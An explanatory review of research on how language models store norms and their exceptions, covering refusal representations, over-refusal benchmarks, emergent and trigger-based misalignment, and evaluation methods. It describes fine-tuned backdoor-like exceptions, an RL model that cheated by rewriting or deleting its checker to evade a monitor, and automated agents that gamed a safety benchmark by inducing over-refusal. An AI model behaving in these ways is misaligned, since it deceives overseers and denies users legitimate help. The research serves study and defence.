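In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Wang and colleagues used this method to train OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice. This also caused broad misalignment, and in its written reasoning the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The grader returned only a score, so the model had no malicious text to copy, and training must have strengthened conduct it could already produce.

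Training on varied tasks may favour traits that work on all of them. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task, training can reward a habit that works only on that task as often as a general strategy, up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, training can reward each specialised habit at most 100 times, but it can still reward the general strategy up to 10,000 times.

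*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where the general strategy is to reason about how to get a high reward. Even if such reasoning is rare at first, enough task variety can make it dominate by the end of training. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026) likewise predict that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across many tasks. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which traits that are already common at the start of training become more common.

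On this reasoning, reinforcement learning could make a model apply a norm more widely but neglect its rarer exceptions, such as court orders. As with weight decay, an exception based on a widely useful principle should be less likely to be neglected. These predictions come from simple mathematical models, and nobody has tested them on a norm with exceptions.

### Judging harm and refusing to help

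Other evidence suggests that norms and their exceptions are stored partly separately. Models such as ChatGPT follow a norm of refusing harmful requests, and earlier studies linked refusal to a low-dimensional feature of a model's activations. Researchers often assumed that this feature also represented whether a request was harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption in chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared activations at the last word or word fragment of the user's request with activations at the end of the whole prompt, after some fixed markers that the chat format adds. They were most interested in cases where a model mistakenly refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one.

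At the first point, activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful. A harmless request that the model went on to refuse lay closer to other harmless requests. At the second point, activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse them, so the same request lay closer to the harmful ones that the model refused. The model refused the request even though it had represented it as harmless.

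Zhao and colleagues also steered the models along a harmfulness direction, taken from the first point, and along a refusal direction. Steering along either could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

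The second result is weaker than the first. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the work, a reader asked what "refusal" meant in this test, since "No" answers the question rather than declining it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may simply encourage words associated with refusal, including "No". The model might then keep saying "No" regardless of what it had judged. The switch to "Certainly" is harder to explain this way, because a direction that only encouraged refusal should not produce it.

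The later paper *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make models accept harmful requests while barely changing how they represent harmfulness.

An exception to a behavioural norm can fail in two ways. A model asked to keep a secret about a poisoned reservoir might not recognise the danger, or might recognise it and still keep the secret. More examples of dangerous situations could help the model recognise the danger, but might do little to make it reveal the secret once it has.

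None of this shows that a norm and its exceptions depend on different weights, because a graded system could make the same mistake. Suppose a model refuses when a score is above zero, and a request to "kill a process" on a computer gets −1 because it is harmless and +2 because it contains an alarming word. The total is +1, so the model refuses, even though it correctly judged the request harmless and that judgement lowered the score.

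Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal similarly across different kinds of risk, while their representations of harmfulness vary more. They suggest this might explain emergent misalignment, because training a model to accept one kind of harmful request could weaken refusal in general. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both the ordinary GPT-4o and a version that had never been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests, and the two became about equally misaligned.

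### Several kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. Many of these directions differed considerably, with a similarity of typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. This helps reconcile the result with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal is similar across kinds of risk.

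Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had a similar effect on how often a model refused. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Gemma 2 9B along the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals to 92 per cent of the first group and 94 per cent of the second. The direction for hate speech raised both to 100 per cent. Differences between the directions would be hard to see when steering is this strong, but the researchers report that weaker steering also raised both kinds of refusal together.

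The wording did differ, with one direction producing short expressions of confusion and another producing moral judgements. A sparse autoencoder revealed a core of features that all the categories shared and many others that appeared in only one or a few.

Different directions are thus poor evidence for different mechanisms. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that, in one model, vectors for sceptical characters reduced sycophancy almost as much as a vector made for that purpose, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. Even if an exception to a norm had its own direction, that alone would not show that an editor could change the norm without affecting the exception.

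### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, which means wrongly refusing a harmless request, looks like a child's mistake of saying "goed" instead of "went". The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs safe prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill a process", with dangerous prompts. A model that reacts only to those words will refuse both.

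Over-refusal still occurs. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model tested just after safety training with a fixed refusal refused 9.2 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest and 76 per cent of the unsafe ones. But *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest's prompts may be getting too easy for the best models.

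Newer tests cover more situations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a test with 580 prompts of 12 types and another with longer conversations, in which earlier messages can show that a later request is harmless. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new questions and finds larger problems than XSTest might suggest. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent for safety but answered only 78 to 84 per cent of harmless borderline questions. Across all the models tested, wrongful refusals were most common for questions about hate and discrimination (16.3 per cent) and much rarer for those about illegal activities (3.3 per cent). Scores on XSTest had a weak negative correlation with scores on the new questions, so a model that does well on one test of exceptions may not do well on another.

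Models that refused more harmful requests in *SSP-Bench* also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. This may be because developers set the threshold for refusal at different levels. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score, and the scores are spread evenly from 2 to 6 for harmful requests and from 0 to 4 for harmless ones that sound alarming. If the model refuses everything above 3, it refuses 75 per cent of the harmful requests and 25 per cent of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises these figures to 100 and 50 per cent. The model then applies the norm more strictly and wrongly refuses more harmless requests, even though it can tell them apart from harmful ones as well as before.

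The comparison with "goed" fails in some important ways. "Go" is a verb, so it falls under the past-tense rule. A question about ending a computer process does not fall under the norm "refuse to help with harm", and is an exception only to a cruder rule such as "refuse requests about killing". A model that refuses the question may have learned the wrong rule or misclassified the question as harmful. A model can also infer from the question's meaning that it is harmless, whereas "went" is arbitrary. Finally, a child gains nothing by saying "goed", but a developer may accept some wrongful refusals in order to block dangerous requests.

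In one way, the models that Zhao and colleagues studied do resemble children learning the past tense. They could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, much as a child, on Pinker's account, can know "went" and still say "goed".

### Exceptions learned in fine-tuning

In the experiments that come closest to teaching a model a norm with an exception, the exception was deliberately harmful. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every dish containing fish included a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were harmless. A fifth of the recipes were poisonous. In effect, the model had an exception for fish dishes to the norm of not harming people.

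They then asked pairs of questions on other subjects, such as what to do when bored on a road trip or on a fishing trip. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent when it was asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.

Because the training data contained only recipes, the exception spread from fish to the sea in general and from poisoning to other kinds of harm. It did not spread to ordinary questions, so the norm still held for cases unlike the exception. Park and Choi saw a similar pattern with numbers, where learning an exception mainly damaged performance on the cases most like it.

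The norm may have survived because four fifths of the recipes were harmless and kept reinforcing it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tests this by training three models only on harmful examples, each containing a trigger phrase. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8 per cent of the time with the trigger and at most 1 per cent of the time without it. Rewording the trigger did not remove the effect. A model can therefore learn an exception without harmless examples to reinforce the norm, provided that something in the prompt marks where the exception applies.

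These results fit separate storage fairly well, since the norm and the exception appear in different contexts and one can change without the other. They also fit a shared rule with a correction. The misaligned answers included kinds of harm that were not in the training data, so the exception must have depended on knowledge the model already had. Fine-tuning may have added only a link between fish and an existing malicious character.

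Further training can also hide such an exception. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Some of the models passed the usual tests but became misaligned again when prompted to answer in a format that resembled code.

### Stored or worked out afresh?

A legitimate exception to a norm usually has a reason, so a model might not need to store it. It could store "keep confidences" and "protect life" as general principles and work out what to do when they conflict. The exception that allows breaking a confidence when someone's life is in danger would then have no location of its own. Damage to the principle of protecting life would weaken similar exceptions to many norms at once, including those about privacy and obeying instructions. Such a model could also make exceptions that nobody had listed, which matters because,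 as Holton argues, a complete list may be impossible.

Alternatively, a model could store the exception as a learned response to certain cues, such as the word "poison". It would then handle familiar cases well but could fail when danger appeared in an unfamiliar form.

*When to Make Exceptions*, a 2022 paper on language models and human moral judgement, belongs to an older line of research on whether models can account for people's views about breaking moral rules. Even a model that matches people closely on familiar cases could do so either by reasoning or from stored examples, so correct answers don't settle whether norms and their exceptions are stored separately.

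Inoculation prompting offers some evidence. When training data contain bad behaviour, developers add an instruction that asks for or permits it, so that the model might treat the behaviour as obedience and not as part of its own character. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* gives two explanations for why this reduces misalignment in ordinary use. The model may attribute the bad answers to the instruction, and so learn nothing harmful about how to behave in general. Or it may become misaligned but learn to behave that way only when the instruction is present.

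These explanations correspond to a derived exception and a stored one. Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, models were misaligned when they received the original instruction and also when they received others with a similar form, including some that meant the opposite. If the models had relied on the reason, instructions with the opposite meaning should not have triggered bad behaviour. The result therefore suggests a stored link between the instruction's form and the behaviour. Misalignment was less common when the training data included written reasoning, but it did not disappear.

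This may not apply to legitimate exceptions. The models learned these bad exceptions quickly, from narrow data with repeated cues. The danger exception appears in many kinds of text, often with an explanation, which should make the reason for it easier to learn. Joad and colleagues cite Kim and Kim (2026), who found that training models on the reasons for refusing, instead of standard refusal phrases, reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe. This suggests reasons help a model apply a norm to the right cases, but it does not show that the model works out each exception afresh.

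An invented norm would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could teach a model never to repeat anything it hears in a fictional club, without mentioning any exceptions, and then ask what it would do if a member announced a plan to poison somebody. Because the model could not have stored an exception to a norm it had just learned, a decision to warn the victim would have to come from a general principle or from similar exceptions to other norms. Researchers could then weaken the model's response to danger in unrelated situations, such as medical emergencies, which should make it less likely to warn the victim only if that decision depends on the general principle.

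A model might also store some exceptions and work out others. People may store a common regular past tense even though they could form it by rule. Similarly, a model might store the familiar exception to confidentiality for a patient who threatens to kill someone, and still be able to work out what to do about a danger that was not in its training data.

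## How can a norm be changed while its legitimate exceptions stay, and how is that tested?

A developer may have to change a norm without knowing how the model stores it. Constrained weight updates and replay can protect exceptions the developer already has examples of. Five other approaches rest on different assumptions about storage, and most depend on recognising when an exception applies. The evidence for them is mainly about refusals, honesty under pressure, cheating on programming tasks and edits to facts, so it applies to keeping confidences only by analogy.

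### Examples that differ in one feature

A developer can train a model on pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that creates the exception. For example, in one conversation, an employee confides to an AI assistant that they scratched the manager's car. In the other, they confide that they loosened its brakes. When the manager asks what the employee said, the assistant should keep the first secret and reveal the second.

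Suppose the model keeps a secret if its score is above zero. Everything the two conversations share adds s to both scores, and the danger in the second conversation adds d to its score. The model should keep the first secret but not the second, so s must be above zero and s + d below zero. No value of s can meet both conditions unless d is negative. If the developer makes the norm stricter by raising s from 1 to 3, training on pairs also has to push d below −3. Training on ordinary secrets alone would leave d unchanged.

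*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a training method that uses such pairs. In the study, AI agents searched for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. One of these models, Gemma 2 2B, could name Canberra as the capital of Australia but would repeat the error when given a document that named Sydney. Training it only to correct false documents might have taught it to contradict every document. The best method therefore paired each false statement with a true one in the same wording, and trained the model to correct the first and continue from the second. It also included harmless formatting instructions, so that the model would not learn to ignore whatever came with a question.

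This method closed 82 per cent of the gap between the model's original honesty score and a perfect one. The best human proposal closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic. The two methods differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pairs.

Paired examples work even if the model doesn't store the rule and its exceptions separately. They suit a graded system or a shared rule with corrections, because they strengthen whatever distinguishes the exception from the rule. They fail when the two examples in each pair also differ in some other way. Suppose every dangerous secret in training mentions poison, and training gives −2 to danger and −2 to the word "poison". With s at 3, a secret about a poisoning scores −1, so the model reveals it. A secret about loosened brakes is also dangerous but scores +1, so the model keeps it.

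### Did the automated researchers measure side effects?

Chen and colleagues measured side effects but report no separate score for legitimate exceptions. In the main experiments, they tested each model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method only if a score fell by a statistically clear margin. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten behaviours. For five of them, including deception and privacy violations, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic says the fixes were made "without degrading capabilities", but these tests cannot show that.

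Some experiments also checked whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests. In one set, agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. On one benchmark, methods that failed the check for wrongful refusals closed 80.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that passed. Some of the models that failed answered as few as 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the check required at least 58 per cent.

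The agents found the same shortcut when they tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 had made the model refuse too much. The highest-scoring submission scored more than twice as high as the best accepted one, but it failed the check for excessive refusal.

A model can lose an exception without refusing too often. It could answer every harmless request in a test for excessive refusals and still fail to warn somebody in danger. For privacy, the researchers tried to correct models that reveal or act on personal information when they should not, but they do not report how often the corrected models still made the disclosures they should have.

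### Steering under a condition

Ordinary steering changes a model's activations for every input, so a vector that makes a model more secretive would also make it keep dangerous secrets. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) add the vector only when the activations meet a condition:

h′ = h + f(s)αv.

Here h is the activation vector, v is the steering vector and α sets the steering strength. The number s measures how closely h lines up with c, the vector that represents the condition. In the simplest version, s is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c. The function f is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

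Lee and colleagues found c by comparing a model's activations on 4,050 harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless ones. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. The table shows how often three models refused new prompts before and after conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
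| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

The models refused far more harmful prompts and only slightly more harmless ones. But some of the harmless prompts, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, are easy to tell from a request to glorify suicide. When Lee and colleagues tried to make a model answer questions on only one subject, it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differed more from the other subjects.

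For the confidence norm, a developer could steer the model towards secrecy unless its activations indicate danger. Suppose the danger direction c is (0, 1) and the threshold is 0.4. An ordinary secret at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0 to c, so the method steers the model towards secrecy. A dangerous secret at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.6, so the method leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If c also responds to talk about danger, an employee's confidential plot for a crime novel might score 0.6 too, and the method would fail to apply the stricter norm to it.

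Conditional steering works like a shared rule with a correction that the developer adds from outside. It can work however the weights store the norm, as long as the activations distinguish the exception from the ordinary case. Later work suggests that this distinction need not depend on subject matter. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses the validity of an argument as the condition, and a variant of the method improved a small Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) extends the approach to several behaviours and languages.

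Conditions can also interfere with one another. Lee and colleagues found that increasing refusal on some subjects while reducing it on others could make the increase less effective. A developer who steers a model towards secrecy in general and towards disclosure in emergencies could face the same problem.

### Edits outside the weights

Another way to protect a model's exceptions is to leave its weights alone and store the change elsewhere. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), does this with three added parts. A memory holds the edits as text, a classifier estimates how likely a new question is to fall within the scope of each edit, and a second, often smaller model answers the questions that do. If the classifier's highest estimate is below 0.5, the original model answers as it did before.

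SERAC stores edits outside the model's weights, a separation similar to the one Mooney and Califf's program made with its list. It applied 75 edits at once with almost no loss of accuracy, while two methods that change weights failed almost completely.

The method's weakness is its scope classifier. In a test of fact checking, the classifier correctly ruled out 99.3 per cent of unrelated claims but only 70.6 per cent of claims closely related to an edit and outside its scope. The claims could be hard to tell apart because they often differed only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 deaths. An exception is likewise closely related to a norm but outside its scope.

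Sending a question to the second model by mistake is likely to produce a wrong answer, because that model contains little information beyond the edit. In a question-answering test, it correctly answered only 4.2 per cent of closely related questions that fell outside the edit's scope. With a broad edit such as "guard confidences more strictly", the classifier may send a case about a dangerous secret to the second model, because the secret is still a confidence. The second model cannot use the exceptions stored in the original model. SERAC is better suited to adding one narrow exception, such as a duty to report fraud.

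Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with a simpler system that stores the activations for each edited question and reuses the new answer when another question's activations are close enough. In the harder question-answering test, the simpler system answered 51.5 per cent of in-scope questions correctly, compared with 91.3 per cent for SERAC. Closeness between activations is therefore a poor way to decide which questions an edit covers.

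### Confining a behaviour to chosen weights

A developer who controls training can make a model store a behaviour in a separate part of its weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose in advance which weights each training example may change. The model still processes the example with all its weights, but the update changes only the chosen ones. The developer can later remove the behaviour by deleting the part that stores it.

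In one experiment, researchers trained a language model so that its predictions of the word "California" were tied to a single entry of the activation vector. That entry also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not selected those words. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once part of a network can handle one case, it also helps with related ones, so the rest of the network has less need to learn them.

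Absorption helps when a developer has identified only some examples of bad behaviour, but it could also put legitimate exceptions at risk. If a developer confined careless disclosures to a removable part of the model, the model might learn to rely on that part for life-saving disclosures too, and deleting it would remove both. Cloud and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Deletion can also damage general ability. Removing the part of a model reserved for virology raised the model's error on ordinary text roughly as much as its error on text about dangerous biology. After a little further training on ordinary text and two biology examples, the error on dangerous biology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text.

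Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by also training the model on some of the text it should keep with the removable part switched off, so that it learns to handle that text without that part. They used this to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and compared it with filtering biology out of the training text. At any given accuracy on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, their method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did, but it slowed the learning of other subjects by 6 per cent. A developer could protect exceptions in the same way, by training on dangerous secrets with the removable part switched off.

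The most relevant evidence on conduct comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning on number puzzles. The model submitted both a solution and the program that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the checker with one that accepted anything, or by deleting the part of the checker that enforced the rules. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

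When the researchers penalised cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped that cheating but deleted the rules in about 26 per cent of its attempts. In their own method, attempts with detected cheating instead updated only a removable set of added weights. With these weights in place, the model replaced the checker in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the researchers deleted them, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they repeated the training but ignored the monitor, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after they deleted the weights.

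Reinforcement learning for secrecy could fail as the penalty did. If a monitor detects only explicit disclosures, penalising them may teach a model to hint at secrets instead. Confining disclosures to removable weights might avoid this, but Ward and colleagues had no legitimate form of cheating to preserve, so their work does not show whether legitimate disclosures would survive.

These methods create separate storage rather than relying on the model to have it, so they mostly have to begin before the model learns the behaviour. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), however, tries to move knowledge the model already has. It applies to models with many subnetworks, called experts, where only a few experts process each word. Hazardous text updates only a removable set of experts, while general text updates only the original experts, with the removable set switched off. This is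 meant to make the original experts gradually lose their hazardous knowledge.

### Teaching the reasons

A developer can also teach a model why a norm exists, so it can work out when the norm stops applying. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does want Claude to follow. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct those rules itself, and to find the best action in cases the rules don't anticipate.

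This approach relies on the model deriving exceptions from general principles, so the exceptions don't have to be stored separately. If a developer makes the norm of keeping confidences stricter and explains that people must be able to ask for help without fear of exposure, the model could infer that this reason does not cover somebody who plans to poison a reservoir. The other approaches depend more on examples or descriptions of when an exception applies.

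The constitution describes what Anthropic intends but does not measure whether it works. Kim and Kim found that training on reasons reduced wrongful refusals, which is encouraging, but those refusals concerned harmful requests, not secrets.

Reasoning can also produce exceptions the developer does not want. A model that has learned to weigh secrecy against people's interests might reveal an affair on the grounds that the spouse would be better off knowing. Some legitimate exceptions, such as the one that lets lawyers disclose client information to collect unpaid fees, are hard to derive from the purpose of confidentiality, so a developer would still have to teach them individually.

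### A test with four groups

Whichever approach a developer uses, finding out whether the exceptions survived requires testing them separately from ordinary cases. Suppose an office assistant sometimes reveals minor secrets when a manager asks, and the developer trains it to stop. The test needs four groups of cases.

| Group | Example | Correct response after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | An employee confides a gambling debt | Keep the secret |
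| Exceptions | An employee confides having loosened the brakes on the manager's car | Warn the manager |
| Near misses | An employee confides the plot of their novel, in which someone loosens the brakes on a manager's car | Keep the secret |
| Unrelated controls | The manager asks for a summary of a public report | Summarise it as before |

Near misses resemble exceptions but still fall under the norm. The exceptions for consent and court orders need their own near misses, such as a colleague who says the employee "wouldn't mind" or a letter in which a lawyer demands information without a court order.

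Mitchell and colleagues set a precedent by testing SERAC on easy and hard questions inside and outside an edit's scope. For an edit that makes a model more secretive, the easy cases inside the scope are ordinary secrets and the hard ones are near misses. Outside the scope, the easy cases are unrelated requests and the hard ones are exceptions. In the harder question-answering test, the scope classifier was right on 98.5 per cent of easy cases and 85.5 per cent of hard ones inside the scope, and on 99.6 per cent of easy cases and 96.7 per cent of hard ones outside it.

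The combination of results helps to identify what went wrong.

| Outcome | Ordinary cases | Exceptions | Near misses | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Better | Same | Same or better | Same |
| Model keeps every secret | Better | Worse | Same or better | Same |
| Model reveals anything that mentions danger | Better | Same or better | Worse | Same |
| General damage | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

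Pairing each exception with a near miss, a similar case where the norm still applies, makes the test stricter. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, a model that reveals everything scores zero, and so does one that reveals nothing. The test pairs should describe different situations from any training pairs, so that the model can't pass by memorising.

The developer should run the same cases before and after the change and check which answers changed. If a model gets 48 of 60 exceptions right both times, it may have kept the same 48, or lost ten and gained ten others. Suppose instead that 14 answers change, 12 from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the change had no overall effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3 per cent of the time.

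When a model handles an exception wrongly, the developer can also ask it directly whether the situation is dangerous and whether danger justifies disclosure. Zhao and colleagues found that models could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, so a model that acts wrongly may still have recognised the exception.

### How averages and small samples mislead

Exceptions are rare, so they have little effect on an overall score. Suppose a test contains 950 ordinary cases and 50 exceptions. A model that gets 98 per cent of the ordinary cases right and 20 per cent of the exceptions right scores

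(950 × 0.98 + 50 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 94.1 per cent.

The model fails on four out of five exceptions, but its overall score of 94.1 per cent still looks good. Failing all of them would lower the score only to 93.1 per cent. If the model had got 90 per cent of the exceptions right before the change, its overall score would have been 97.6 per cent, so the drop would have been only 3.5 points.

Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the score to 59 per cent, which shows that there is a problem but not where it is. Chen and colleagues combined their safety benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. This makes it harder for a good result on one benchmark to make up for a poor result on another, but separate scores are still easier to interpret. Each kind of exception may also need its own score. If a test has 20 cases about consent, 20 about danger and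 10 about court orders, a model can fail every court-order case and still get 80 per cent of the exceptions right.

A model can get a perfect score on a small group of exceptions and still fail some of the others. If it fails a proportion p of exceptions, the probability that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.046 for n = 60 and p = 0.05. Passing all 60 therefore rules out failure rates above about 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but a model that fails one exception in 25 could still pass. For large n, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

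| Independent cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the 60 cases consist of 20 each on consent, danger and court orders, a model that passes them all could still plausibly fail up to 14 per cent of the time on any one exception. Rewording the same situation adds even less information. If the 60 cases are ten versions each of six situations, and a model tends to pass or fail all versions of a situation together, the developer has only about six independent cases. Passing all six leaves failure rates of up to 39 per cent plausible.

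Small samples can also hide a real decline. Suppose a developer tests 50 exceptions and rejects a change only if the 95 per cent ranges for the scores before and after it do not overlap, much as Chen and colleagues did for general ability. By the usual approximation, a score of 80 per cent would have to fall to about 55 per cent before the developer rejected the change. It is safer to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and then collect enough cases to rule out a larger one.

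### Exceptions that nobody listed

These statistics apply only to the kinds of case in the test. A model could pass 2,995 cases about consent, danger and court orders and still fail an exception that the developer never thought of. If Holton is right that a norm can bind people without a complete list of its exceptions, a longer list will probably not fully solve this problem.

A developer can estimate the risk by leaving one kind of exception out of training and using it only in the test. For example, they could teach the exceptions for consent and danger, test on court orders, then repeat with a different exception left out each time. If the model usually handles the missing one, it is more likely to handle others that nobody has listed. Chen and colleagues' results show why the test should differ in kind from the training target. Their agents optimised a single benchmark for resisting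 malicious instructions hidden in data. The best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but the figures were −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two others it had not optimised.

Developers can also ask doctors, lawyers and counsellors to describe difficult cases without showing them the list. If they collect 200 cases and six kinds of exception appear only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will involve a new kind is about 6/200, or 3 per cent. The estimate assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and it doesn't measure how serious a missing exception might be.

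AI models can help search for further cases. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents situations to test another and a judge scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and scored the conversations, so both steps could have missed an exception it did not recognise.

A developer can look for lost exceptions without listing them in advance by running the old and new models on a large sample of conversations about secrets. People then review only the cases where one model reveals the secret and the other keeps it. They could find, for example, that the new, stricter model no longer tells a beekeeper's doctor about an allergy the beekeeper had asked it to keep secret. The review will miss exceptions that never occur in the sample and those the old model already got wrong.
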